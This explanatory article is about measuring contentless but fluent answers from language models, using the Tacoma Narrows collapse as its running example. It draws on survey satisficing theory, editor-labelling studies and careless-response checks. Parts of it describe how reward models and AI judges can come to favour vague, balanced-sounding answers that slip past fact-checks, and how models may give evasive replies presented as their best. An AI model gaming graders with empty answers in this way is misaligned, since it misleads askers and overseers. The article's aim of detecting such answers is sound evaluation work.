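# Detecting fluent but contentless answers from language models

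## Fluent answers that say little, and what survey research calls satisficing

A contentless answer is a fluent, on-topic reply that tells a competent asker almost nothing relevant beyond what the question already implied. Language models can produce such answers on almost any subject without factual errors, so a check for correctness will not find them. Much of the useful theory comes from survey researchers, who have dealt with a version of this problem for decades because people who fill in questionnaires also settle for answers that merely look acceptable.

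Take the question "Why did the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse?" The bridge, a suspension bridge in Washington State, twisted itself apart in a gale on 7 November 1940, four months after it opened. A model might give any of these four answers, all invented for illustration:

- "The wind set off torsional flutter: the deck began to twist, and its own twisting then drew in more and more energy from the wind. The deck was shallow, narrow and solid-sided, so it had little stiffness to resist."
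- "The collapse resulted from a complex interplay of engineering and environmental factors."
- "Gusts arrived in time with the bridge's natural frequency, and the resonance shook it to pieces."
- "I don't know."

The flutter answer follows the main explanation in *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, a history page by the Washington State Department of Transportation (WSDOT). The deck had solid steel girders only eight feet deep, and its centre span was 72 times as long as it was wide. Shortly after 10 a.m. a band holding one of the main cables slipped, and the deck went from heaving up and down to twisting. From then on the deck's own motion produced the forces that moved it.

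The resonance answer is wrong, but it has a long history. In *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse*, Olson, Wolf and Hook (2015) found it in the *New York Times* two days after the disaster and again in David Halliday and Robert Resnick's physics textbooks in the early 1960s. Later authors rejected it. Resonance is strongest when the frequency of an outside push matches a structure's natural frequency, but the twisting at Tacoma kept growing as the wind speed rose.

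### Five properties that are easy to confuse

Specificity is how much an answer rules out. The flutter answer rules out bad steel, an overloaded roadway and an earthquake, and it would be false of a bridge with a deep, stiff deck. The interplay answer rules out almost nothing, since it fits the Niagara-Clifton Bridge, which fell in 1889, equally well. Some answers fall in between. In March 1941 a federal board of engineers blamed the "random action of turbulent wind". WSDOT calls that phrase ambiguous, but it does point to the wind, and the board also named the bridge's excessive flexibility.

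Informativeness is how much an answer reduces the asker's uncertainty about what they asked. A specific answer can still be uninformative. "A 600-foot section of roadway broke loose at 11:02 a.m. and fell into Puget Sound" is exact and, according to Olson and colleagues, true, but it doesn't help someone who asked why the bridge collapsed. Informativeness also depends on who is asking, since a bridge engineer would learn nothing from being told that the cause was flutter.

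Accuracy is separate from both. The interplay answer is accurate, since engineering and the environment did interact, so a checker that looks only for errors will pass it. The resonance answer is a case of false specificity, meaning precise detail that is invented or wrong, and it will pass a checker that looks only for detail. The word "resonance" alone would be harder to mark wrong, because loose definitions of the term also cover motion that feeds itself.

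Hedging is wording that weakens a claim, such as "may" or "in some cases". An answer can be empty without it. The interplay answer contains no hedge, though people often treat hedging as the mark of an empty answer. A hedge can also improve an answer by reporting real uncertainty. "Torsional flutter probably brought the bridge down, though engineers still dispute some of the details" has a hedge in each half and is better for them, since WSDOT reports that experts still disagree about parts of the explanation. Other hedges merely avoid commitment, as in "various factors may have played some role".

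A model abstains when it openly states that it does not know or will not answer. The asker learns as little about the bridge from "I don't know" as from the interplay answer, but after "I don't know" they know to look elsewhere.

### Satisficing, from Simon to Krosnick

The economist Herbert Simon called settling for a good-enough option "satisficing". In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he traced his interest in how people really decide to a 1934–35 study of public playgrounds in Milwaukee. Two groups of officials kept disagreeing over how to divide money between maintaining the grounds and supervising children's play. According to economics textbooks, they should have balanced the marginal returns on the two, but they couldn't because nobody had a way to measure those returns.

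The classical theory of choice requires a person to know every option and every consequence, and to have a consistent way to compare them. Simon proposed a more manageable method, in which a person sets an aspiration, a level that an option has to reach, and takes the first option they find that reaches it. Someone selling a house, for example, can set a price and accept the first offer that meets it, without a model of the whole market. Aspirations rise where good options are plentiful and fall where they are scarce. Simon considered this method reasonable for people with limited time and information.

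When a survey respondent satisfices, the respondent saves effort but the researcher gets poor data. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin brought Simon's idea into survey research in 1987, and Krosnick (1991) set out the full theory in the journal *Applied Cognitive Psychology*. The theory rests on a model of answering that psychologists were developing in the same years. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) describes a version in which a respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings, forms a judgement from them and uses it to select a response. For example, a careful respondent asked how satisfied they are with local schools decides what "satisfied" covers, thinks back over several years of dealings with the schools, weighs the good against the bad and finds the point on the scale that matches.

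A respondent can cut this short in two ways, which Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, calls weak and strong satisficing. In the weak form, the respondent goes through all four steps carelessly, for example by basing their answer on the one annoying letter they remember from the school. In the strong form, they skip recall and judgement, read the question superficially, and look to its wording for a cue to a response "that can be easily selected and defended if necessary". The interplay answer looks much like strong satisficing. Anyone could write it from the question alone, since a bridge is a piece of engineering and stands outdoors, and nobody could show it to be wrong.

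Tourangeau and Rasinski describe an experiment in which respondents relied on cues of this kind when they were asked about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before the US Congress. After neutral questions, 12.5% favoured the bill. Immediately after a block of questions about inflation, 27.5% did, apparently because respondents took it for a measure against inflation. The psychologists place this effect in the interpretation step and do not call it satisficing, but the respondents were plainly getting their opinion of the bill from the questionnaire.

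Krosnick predicted six behaviours from people who satisfice. The table sorts them into weak and strong forms and adds a tally from *Satisficing in Surveys* (Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues, 2019), which reviewed 141 articles. An article counts for the theory if it found more of the behaviour where the theory predicts more, and against it if it found less. An article can count both for and against the theory.

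| Behaviour | Form | Articles studying it | For the theory | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the first acceptable option | Weak | 33 | 22 | 6 |
| Agreeing with whatever the question asserts | Weak | 24 | 8 | 6 |
| Endorsing the status quo | Strong | 1 | no tally | no tally |
| Failing to differentiate (rating different things alike) | Strong | 37 | 15 | 12 |
| Saying "don't know" | Strong | 38 | 24 | 8 |
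| Answering at random | Strong | 2 | no tally | no tally |

The first row covers both kinds of order effect. People who read a list of options lean towards the early ones, while people who hear it mostly lean towards the last, which are still fresh in memory. The tendency to agree with statements is not in doubt. Across ten studies that Krosnick cites, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, yet only 42% disagreed with its opposite. But the review casts doubt on whether low effort explains this, since some people and cultures may simply be readier to agree.

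Three conditions encourage satisficing: a difficult task, low ability and low motivation. Krosnick expected them to multiply one another's effects, and Roberts and colleagues write his formula as

p(satisficing) = a₁ × task difficulty / (a₂ × ability × a₃ × motivation)

where the a's are weights. Nothing in the formula keeps the result below 1, so it is better to read it as a tendency than as a true probability. The multiplication is the part with real content. It implies that a hard question does the most damage when the respondent is both less able and bored, and that strong motivation can partly make up for low ability.

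The evidence supports the separate conditions better than it supports the formula. Of the articles that examined task difficulty, 74% found a significant effect; the figures were 68% for motivation and 61% for ability. But of the 64 articles that looked at more than one condition, and so could have tested whether they combine, only half reported that they did. Roberts and colleagues also point out that very few studies measure satisficing directly. Most infer it from the behaviours it is meant to explain, and when the expected pattern fails to appear, researchers tend to conclude that nobody was satisficing, not that the theory is wrong. Journals' preference for positive results may also make the theory look better supported than it is. The theory is still very useful for describing low-effort answers, but it is less secure as an explanation of what goes on in a respondent's head. *Architectural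 Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) extends the comparison to language models, but similar answers need not have the same cause.

Krosnick's list of satisficing behaviors includes answering "don't know", which counts as satisficing when a respondent has an opinion but wants to avoid the work of finding it. It is the right answer when a respondent has no opinion or a model lacks the fact requested.

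### Reward models and AI judges

Survey respondents decide for themselves what answer is good enough. For a language model, that standard comes largely from how its answers are graded during training and testing, and much of that grading is now automatic.

A reward model is a grader that developers build from people's choices, for use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They have the language model write two or more answers to each of many prompts, and ask people which answer they prefer. They then train a second network, usually a language model altered to put out a single number in place of text, to score the preferred answer higher. In the most common form of the method, the gap between two scores stands for a probability:

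P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The reward model then scores new answers from the language model in place of the raters, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour. The formula uses only which answer raters chose, with no term for truth or informativeness, so if they chose the interplay answer because it sounded balanced, the reward model can learn to give higher scores to answers that sound balanced.

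An AI judge is a language model prompted to grade answers. The prompt contains the question, one answer or a pair of them, grading instructions, and sometimes a reference answer written by a person. The judge returns a mark or names a winner, often with a short explanation. Researchers use judges to compare models on open-ended questions that have no answer key, and developers also use them in place of human raters to produce the preferences that train other models. Developers can change a judge's standard by editing a sentence of the prompt, whereas changing a reward model's standard normally requires collecting new choices and training it again. The wording of the prompt matters because a judge told to reward answers that are "clear, accurate and balanced" would give the interplay answer high marks on all three.

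### Why the fault is hard to catch

Suppose a model stretches the interplay answer to a paragraph: "Suspension bridges must cope with many forces, including wind. At Tacoma Narrows, design decisions and weather conditions combined to produce a failure. The event changed how engineers approach the design of long bridges." Every sentence is true. WSDOT confirms the last one, since the US government now requires wind-tunnel analysis for bridges built with federal money. A fact-checker could check each sentence and find no errors, because the problem is what the paragraph leaves out.

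To notice the gap, a grader has to know, or stop to work out, that a real answer would say the deck twisted and explain why it could. The resonance answer is much easier to catch because it makes a definite claim that anyone can look up. A hurried rater comparing the two therefore has a more concrete reason to reject the resonance answer than the vague one. Counting true claims makes this worse, because the three bland sentences score three out of three, while a full account of the collapse, including the slipping cable band and the solid girders, gives the checker many more chances to find a mistake.

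## Deciding what counts as a contentless answer

Anyone counting contentless answers must first decide which answers qualify, and the count can vary widely with that decision, even when people use the same written guide. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) gave three professional copy-editors 55 texts and a list of faults to look for, including low information density, meaning wordy or generic text that conveys little. Two of the editors found this fault in about 7% of the texts between them. Pairs that included the third editor found it in about half, so the third editor must have made nearly all of those marks.

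The definition of a contentless answer, one from which a "competent asker" learns "almost nothing", is similarly open to interpretation. Graders will read both phrases differently unless someone defines them beforehand.

### What to label, and for whom

A grader can label a whole answer or highlight the passages at fault. Highlighting works well for padding, which is text a grader can mark, but less well for contentless answers, where the problem is missing information. If a model buried the flutter answer in two paragraphs of filler, a careful grader would highlight most of the text, even though the answer would still tell the asker why the bridge fell. The interplay answer has no particular word to highlight. It makes more sense to have graders label the whole answer and highlight any words that carry content.

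The label can be yes or no, or a point on a scale. Yes/no labels give a rate directly, but graders have to decide one way or the other on in-between answers such as the federal board's "random action of turbulent wind". A scale keeps those answers separate if each point has a description. Shaib and colleagues included a five-point annoyance scale in their guide on which 1 meant the most annoying text and 5 the least, and a hurried grader could easily reverse it. A short scale, with the cut-off for "contentless" fixed before grading starts, gives a rate and still preserves the middle cases.

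It is harder to decide whose knowledge to use as the baseline. An engineer would call "the wind brought it down" empty, but a novice may learn something from it. If the baseline is an expert, even the flutter answer counts as contentless, while almost any sentence passes if the baseline is someone who knows nothing about bridges. A workable compromise is an adult who understands the question and has ordinary general knowledge but hasn't studied the subject. The grader should know the subject or have a reference answer, and judge what this imagined asker would learn.

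### Answers to leave out of the count

Graders should count an open "I don't know" separately as an abstention and report the number of abstentions, because otherwise a model that declined every hard question would get a perfect score. A hedge that reports real uncertainty should never count against an answer. When someone requests a broad overview of bridge failures, graders should expect general statements, though "bridges fail for many reasons" would be contentless even as an overview. A clarifying question is a good reply when the answer depends on something the asker left out, but "Which aspect of the collapse interests you?" is a poor reply to a plain question about why the bridge fell.

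*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's written rules for its Claude models, makes many of the same distinctions. It counts "epistemic cowardice" as a breach of honesty, defining it as giving "deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy or to placate people". It also objects to wishy-washy replies given out of needless caution and to caveats that serve no purpose. But it says Claude should admit uncertainty or ignorance, ask for clarification when a request is truly ambiguous, and by default keep its own opinions on subjects such as abortion to itself.

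Askell and colleagues distinguish acceptable reticence from evasion by whether Claude is open about it. Claude may decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, but it should make clear that it is declining, and it should not give a weaker answer while implying that this is its best. Graders can apply the same test by counting an open refusal as an abstention and a vague reply presented as an answer as contentless. They can't judge whether a reply is "deliberately" vague, because nobody can determine a motive from the text of an answer, so a codebook has to base its criteria on what the asker knows after reading the answer.

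OpenAI's counterpart is the *Model Spec*, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), lists "maximizing helpfulness and freedom for our users" among its general principles. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The clarification about premises matters for grading because correcting a false premise can be informative. If someone asks why the bridge collapsed in 1950, "It collapsed in 1940" tells them something even though it gives no cause. The release notes also describe a March 2026 update to one model, GPT-5.3 Instant, that cut unnecessary caveats. These rules and updates show what a developer is aiming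 for, but Anthropic itself warns that Claude may fall short of its constitution, so graders still have to check the answers.

### What happened when professional editors tried

"Slop" is a popular insult for low-quality AI text, and Shaib and colleagues wanted a definition that people could apply. They asked 19 experts, most of them from language technology and writing, to define the word and list its signs. They sorted the replies into seven types of fault, called codes, under three themes. The table shows how many experts raised each one. The last column shows how well three editors later agreed on each code in news articles, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

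| Theme | Code | Fault | Experts | Agreement (AC1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Density | Many words, little information | 5 | 0.45 |
| Information utility | Relevance | Does not address the question or task | 9 | 0.22 |
| Information quality | Factuality | Wrong, invented or misleading claims | 7 | 0.76 |
| Information quality | Bias | One-sided, or lacking a viewpoint where one is needed | 2 | 0.67 |
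| Style quality | Structure | Repetition; formulaic patterns | 7; 2 | 0.51 |
| Style quality | Coherence | Hard to follow | 6 | 0.39 |
| Style quality | Tone | Unnatural language; wordiness; needless jargon; wrong voice | 4; 5; 1; 3 | 0.20 |

Contentless answers fall under information utility, but they can fit either of its two codes, relevance and density, so two careful editors could easily code the same empty sentence differently. The guide's example of poor relevance is a contentless answer: a reply to "How can I improve my marathon time?" that lists the health benefits of running. Its description of low density includes generic statements that would fit almost any context, which also describes the interplay answer. The researchers began with a separate code for vagueness and merged it into density. Later, when they matched their codes to another list of writing faults, they put "Lack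 of Specificity and Detail" under relevance.

Five copy-editors took part in a pilot, and three of them then labelled the full set. They had 15 to 30 years' experience. The news texts came from an earlier collection that pairs published articles with AI versions written from the same headlines. The other texts were language models' answers to real Bing searches, based on pages the search engine had found. The editors read each text, decided whether it was slop, and then highlighted and coded the faults. Articles averaged 871 words and took 10 to 15 minutes to label, while answers averaged 55 words and took 4 to 7 minutes. The agreement figures come from the 45 articles and 10 answers that all three editors labelled.

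The editors barely agreed on the yes/no question. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 for the three pairs of editors across all the shared texts, and was −0.15, 0.06 and 0.29 on news alone. They agreed more on which passages to highlight, with between 65% and 80% of the text that one editor highlighted in the articles overlapping with another's highlights. These percentages are somewhat inflated because the published scoring procedure gives a pair a perfect score wherever neither highlighted anything. In the pilot, most disputes were about terminology and how much to mark, and fewer were about which passages were bad.

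### Why rare faults make agreement look worse

Two graders who say no to almost everything will agree most of the time by luck. Measures of agreement try to remove that luck, and kappa and Gwet's AC1 do so with the same formula:

agreement score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa and AC1 differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Kappa multiplies the two graders' yes rates together, does the same with their no rates, and adds the two products. AC1 uses 2q(1 − q), where q is the graders' average yes rate, so its estimate shrinks towards zero as a fault becomes rare. The counts below are made up, with 55 texts and three disagreements in each column.

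| | Rare fault | Common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders say yes | 1 | 26 |
| Only the first says yes | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second says yes | 2 | 2 |
| Both say no | 51 | 26 |
| Observed agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

In the rare column, chance agreement is 91% under kappa, so three disagreements account for almost two-thirds of the remaining 9%. Under AC1, chance agreement is only 9%, so the same three disagreements barely lower the score. Neither number is enough on its own. The graders agreed on only one of the four texts that either of them flagged, which can't be seen from an AC1 of 0.94.

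The rare column reproduces the density scores that Shaib and colleagues report for their first two editors, a kappa of 0.37 and an AC1 of 0.94. Much of the apparent agreement on density comes from these two editors agreeing that it was hardly ever a problem. Across all three editors and both kinds of text, density had an AC1 of 0.55, which compares well with the yes/no results, but the pairs that included the third editor had scores of only 0.23 and 0.30.

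The rarity of the yes/no label explains only a little of its poor kappas, though the researchers blame it for them. The editors called an average of 34% of articles slop, and at that rate chance agreement is 55% under kappa and 45% under AC1, much closer than in the rare column. AC1 for the same labels was also low, at 0.12, 0.28 and 0.42 on news. The editors did disagree about what slop was, as the researchers partly expected of a first impression. Anyone reporting agreement on contentless answers should print the four counts beside the score, so that readers can see how often graders agreed that the fault was present.

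### What the yes/no label picked up

Shaib and colleagues then found that all seven highlighted faults predicted an editor's verdict. Relevance, density and tone predicted it best, with nearly equal coefficients in the statistical model (0.06, 0.05 and 0.05). But the editors agreed least on relevance and tone. They also weighed the faults differently. On news, density was the only significant predictor for one editor and one of four for another, and there were none for the third.

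For the short answers to searches, factual errors and poor structure were instead the best predictors. The researchers suggest that 55 words may be too few for density, relevance or tone to show. In studies of question answering, graders who are asked only about general quality may therefore catch mistakes and clumsy structure but miss an answer that is accurate, tidy and empty. It is safer to ask them about emptiness directly.

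Software did not reproduce the editors' verdicts well. The researchers trained simple statistical models on measurable features of the texts, such as sentence structure, vocabulary and estimates of density. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen slop text above a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best models used sentence structure alone and scored 0.64 (±0.06) and 0.68 (±0.09). A reward model trained on editors' judgements of writing did little better. Its scores had a correlation with the slop label of 0.25 on news and 0.15 on the short answers.

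Language models did worse still when given the editors' guide and asked for a yes or no. Kappa with the human labels was 0.01 for GPT-5, −0.01 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.03 for o3-mini. GPT-5 labeled only 8% of the texts as slop. The editors agreed with 38% of those labels, compared with about 34% expected if the texts had been picked at random. GPT-5 flagged only 12% of the texts that the editors had rejected.

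Finding the faulty passages was no easier. Editors had also highlighted only 14% of the characters that GPT-5 highlighted, or 13% when the prompt included five worked examples. A much smaller model, Qwen-7B, reached 32% after training on the task. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about one code at a time, it instead found low density in every article, while the editors found it in 32%. The paper also gives GPT-5 an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.90 for identifying articles with a density fault. That is hard to reconcile with those two rates, because a grader that flagged every article would score only about 0.48 if 32% had the fault. OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, and newer models may well do better, but confirming that would require comparing their judgments with people's.

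### A short codebook

Graders use the codebook below to judge whether an answer is contentless, separately from whether it is accurate. They should assume the person asking has ordinary general knowledge but has not studied the subject. Two graders should apply the codebook independently, and each should know the subject or have a reference answer.

1. Before reading the answer, write down what the question already implies and what sort of fact would answer it. For the bridge, the question implies a built structure, outdoors, that fell. A cause would answer it.
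2. If the reply openly abstains, asks a clarifying question that it needs to ask, or corrects a false premise, record that and stop. If the asker requested an overview, judge the answer against that request.
3. Cross out whatever repeats the question's implications or has no bearing on what was asked. Highlight any words that still tell the asker something.
4. Score what is left. Give 0 if almost nothing remains, 1 if the answer narrows the possibilities but leaves out the main point, and 2 if it answers the question. Only a 0 counts as contentless.
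5. Record separately whether the answer is accurate. Do not lower the content score for a hedge, an error or bad style.

Labels for types of wording, such as "empty rhetoric" or "weasel words", can go in a notes column, but they do not change the score. Applied to answers about the bridge, the codebook gives these results:

| Answer | What the asker learns about the cause | Score | Accurate? | Contentless? |
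|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torsional flutter, with the deck's weaknesses explained | The deck's twisting fed on the wind, and the deck was too flexible to resist | 2 | Yes | No |
| "Torsional flutter probably brought the bridge down, though engineers still dispute some of the details" | The name of the cause, and how settled it is | 1 | Yes | No |
| "Random action of turbulent wind" | Wind was responsible | 1 | In part | No |
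| "A complex interplay of engineering and environmental factors" | Nothing | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| A section of roadway fell at 11:02 a.m. | Nothing | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Gusts matched the bridge's natural frequency | A definite cause, but the wrong one | 2 | No | No |
| "I don't know" | Nothing, and the reply admits it | None | Not applicable | No, abstention |

The hedged flutter answer gets a 1 because "torsional flutter" means little to someone who hasn't studied engineering. An engineer who didn't know this particular case might give it a 2, so the codebook has to specify who is asking the question.

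The three-sentence version of the interplay answer is harder to score. It mentions wind, but only as something that all suspension bridges must cope with, and then attributes the collapse to "design decisions and weather conditions". One grader might give it a 1 for hinting at wind. The codebook needs a rule for such cases, and a sensible one is to count only what an answer asserts about the case in question. Under that rule, this answer gets a 0. Graders should settle such rules on a practice set, as Shaib's editors did in their pilot, and then score fresh answers without conferring.

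## Adapting survey checks for low-effort answers to language models

Survey researchers use the term careless responding for filling in a questionnaire with little regard for the questions, and they have standard checks for it. Meade and Craig tested several of these checks in simulations in an influential 2012 paper. *Dealing with Careless Responding in Survey Data* (Ward and Meade, 2023) later reviewed the field and recommended different levels of screening. *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (Bowling, Huang and DeSimone, 2025) estimates that 5% to 15% of survey responses are notably careless, and far more people may be careless for part of a questionnaire.

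Most of the checks need only the answers, so they are easy to run on a language model's output. But survey researchers designed them to catch people who ignore the question, and a contentless answer stays on topic. A check can therefore measure something different in a model's answers than it does in people's.

### How well the checks work on people

*Careless responding detection revisited* (Goldammer, Stöckli et al., 2024) tested 14 indices of careless responding in experiments that induced carelessness in some participants. In the first study, 357 conscripts watched a five-minute video of a would-be non-commissioned officer and rated his personality on 60 items. The researchers asked one group to answer honestly, another to answer carelessly for the last third of the items, and another to answer carelessly throughout. They also told both careless groups to avoid detection. The table gives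 the AUROC of seven checks for identifying careless participants, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Check | Calculation | Careless in last third | Careless throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long runs | Longest run of identical answers | No better than chance | 0.64 |
| Low variation | Standard deviation of one person's answers | No better than chance | 0.62 |
| Outlying pattern | Distance from the average pattern of answers | 0.84 | 0.79 |
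| Response time | Average time per item | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Attention items | Average agreement with statements that can't be true | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Opposite items | Correlation between answers to pairs of opposite statements | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Split halves | Correlation between scores on two halves of each scale | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Attention items, probably the most familiar check, did worse than several calculations that respondents never notice. With the cut-off set to flag 5% of careful people, attention items caught 35% of those who were careless at the end, while all the working indices together caught 69%. The R package *careless* (2023) computes most of these indices.

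### What changes when the respondent is a model

Twenty straight answers of "strongly disagree" look suspicious when the survey statements cover different subjects or are worded in opposite directions. Counting consecutive identical answers also works on a model that picks from fixed options, but only if the model sees all the questions in one conversation. In most tests, each question goes to the model separately, so the length of a run depends on how the question file was sorted.

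A check for low variation does not depend on the order of the answers, so it transfers more easily. For 20 items on a five-point scale, Bowling and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0 for someone who answers 1 every time. Changing one answer to a 2 breaks the run but raises the standard deviation only to 0.22, and alternating between 1 and 2 raises it to 0.51. The maximum is 2.05. The human cut-offs do not transfer, though. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models fill in a 68-item workplace questionnaire in the role of real Lithuanian employees. The standard deviation within a questionnaire was 0.79 for the models and 1.19 for the employees, so a cut-off that suits people would flag a lot of ordinary model output.

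Open text has no scale points, so the nearest counterpart is to compare whole answers. A model fails to differentiate, in Krosnick's sense, when its answers to different questions are almost as similar as its repeated answers to the same question. Suppose two models each answer three questions twice: why the Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell, why a certain bank failed and why a certain harvest was poor. The similarity scores below are invented and run from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

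| Answers compared | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge with bridge | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Bank with bank | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Harvest with harvest | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Average for the same question | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Bridge with bank | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Bridge with harvest | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Bank with harvest | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Average for different questions | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Different ÷ same | 0.25 | 0.90 |

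Model B gives much the same answer whatever the subject, as would a model that attributed everything to a complex interplay of factors. House style can also produce a high ratio, because answers with the same opening and closing list look alike even when they are informative. Words copied from the question lower the ratio, because two empty answers look different if one mentions a bridge and the other a bank. It is best to delete both the house-style text and the copied words before comparing answers. If the sampling settings make the model repeat itself word for word, the same-question average rises to 1 and the ratio looks better than it should.

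For outlying patterns, the usual index is the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is

D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

where x is one person's set of answers, m is the average set and S is the covariance matrix, which records how the answers vary together. It gives extra weight to unusual combinations. For a model, x could hold measurements of an answer, such as its length and how many names and figures it contains. The index relies on most respondents being attentive, an assumption that *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding* spells out. In a model's output the generic answer may well be the typical one, and the flutter answer would then be the outlier. The average and the covariances should therefore come from answers that people have already judged informative.

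Response time works poorly as a check on language models. For surveys, Bowling and colleagues describe a cut-off of two seconds per item, so a page of 20 items is flagged if it is finished in under 40 seconds. A model's response time depends mostly on how much it writes and how busy the servers are. Counting tokens, the words and word fragments that a model produces one at a time, removes the effect of server load, but a padded contentless answer still takes more tokens than a short, specific one such as "torsional flutter". The length of the reasoning that some models write before they answer is closer to what survey researchers want to time, though a model may need very little reasoning for a fact it has learned well.

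Attention items are either statements that nobody could truthfully agree with, such as "I work 14 months in a year", or plain instructions, such as "please select slightly agree". *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that language models follow instructions reliably. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tests to 211 people in person and to a range of AI agents. Five tests, including typing patterns and instructions in transparent text, separated the people from the agents, but the ordinary attention check did not. A model could obey an instruction to end with the word "blue" and still give the interplay answer. A better planted item is a detail that an informative answer must take into account. If the prompt includes the detail that the asker already knows the wind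 was to blame, an answer that only blames the wind fails.

Surveys can include pairs of opposite statements to catch people who agree with both. Language models tend to pass this check because their answers are too consistent. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė warn that such answers make measures of consistency look better than they would with human data.

Shuffling the answer options works better on models than on people. A person would notice the same question repeated in six different orders, so survey researchers vary the order between respondents and learn how it affects the group. A model doesn't remember earlier sessions, so a researcher can ask it the same question in every order, using a new session each time, and see which answers change.

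### Li's test with shuffled and reversed questions

In *Old Experience Helps*, Li (2025) had Meta's Llama 3.1 models sort 816 biomedical papers by their main contribution, using only the abstracts. The models had 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Experts had already labelled 645 of the papers as new findings, 109 as technical advances and 62 as interesting hypotheses.

Li limited each reply to a single token, the letter of an option, and then repeated the question in five altered forms. Two forms shuffled the labels among the letters, so that "new finding" might move from C to A. Two others kept each label with its letter and changed only the order of the options. The fifth asked instead which pair of types was not the paper's main contribution.

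The smallest model changed 10.5% to 25.4% of its labels, depending on the alteration, while the largest changed a little over 5% on average. Reversal, which asks the model to choose the pair of types that a paper is *not* about, gave the strongest signal, and Li recommends it to researchers who can run only one check. But reversal also makes the task harder, so some of those changes may come from misreading the negative.

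Labels for hypotheses, the rarest type, changed most often in most of the tests. Among new findings, labels that changed were less accurate than labels that stayed the same, as expected, but among hypotheses they were often more accurate. This is probably because a model that tends to call everything a new finding will consistently mislabel hypotheses, so a label that changes is more likely to be right.

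The changes were large enough to alter a research result. Li used the labels to test whether technical advances attract fewer citations than new findings. With the 70-billion-parameter model's original labels, technical advances attracted roughly 36% fewer citations. With its labels from the reversed question, the gap was about 7% and no longer statistically significant.

Li also proposed a reliability score, the R-score, which requires no shuffling. The model gets a separate yes/no question for each category, such as whether the paper's main contribution is a technical advance. Li takes the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" each time, rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and measures how far they are from an even split:

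R = Σ pᵢ ln( pᵢ / (1/k) )

Here pᵢ is the rescaled probability of category i and k is the number of categories. With three categories, R ranges from 0 when the probability is split evenly to about 1.10 when one category has all of it.

| Rescaled probabilities | R | Li's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.70 | High from here up |
| 0.75, 0.125, 0.125 | 0.36 | Moderate from here up |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.06 | Low from here up |
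| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | Very low |

For one paper on predators and prey, the largest model gave 0.498 to "new finding", which matched the experts' label, and 0.384 to "technical advance". The model's label counts as correct, but R is only 0.13, so the score adds information that a count of correct labels would miss.

Li's abstract states that about half of the "correct" labels in rare categories were unreliable, but in the detailed results that description fits only the smallest model. These results give the share of all labels, correct or not, with an R of 0.36 or less. For hypotheses, that share was 59.7% for the smallest model, 12.9% for the middle one and 16.1% for the largest.

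The score's rescaling step can make a label look reliable even when the model rejects every category. For example, a model that gives "Yes" probabilities of 0.018, 0.001 and 0.001 rejects all three categories, but rescaling turns these into 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the label is graded as high reliability. Anyone using R should also look at the raw probabilities.

A bigger problem is that contentless answers can pass any test of stability. The interplay answer never depended on the details of the question, so it would survive any rewording or reordering, and a model that gave it every time would look perfectly reliable. Shuffling the options can expose a careless choice between them, but an open-text answer may stay the same because it is empty.

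### Option order, then and now

Much of the early evidence that models answer surveys carelessly came from multiple-choice questions. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested 43 models on questions from the American Community Survey, a large US Census Bureau survey. The models tended to choose whichever answer was labelled A. When the researchers randomised the order of the options, the answers moved towards an even spread across them, regardless of the model's size or training data. This undermined earlier attempts to identify whose opinions a model represents, because models seemed to resemble whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers.

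In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2024), Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues tested whether language models' response biases match those of people. They wrote 2,578 pairs of questions. Some pairs differed in a way known to sway human respondents, such as the order of the options or a leading phrase. Others differed only by typos and scrambled letters, which people cope with easily. None of the nine models matched the human pattern on all five biases, and all nine shifted significantly in response to some of the typos. Llama 2 70b came closest to people, but it still reacted to scrambled text on three of the five types of question.

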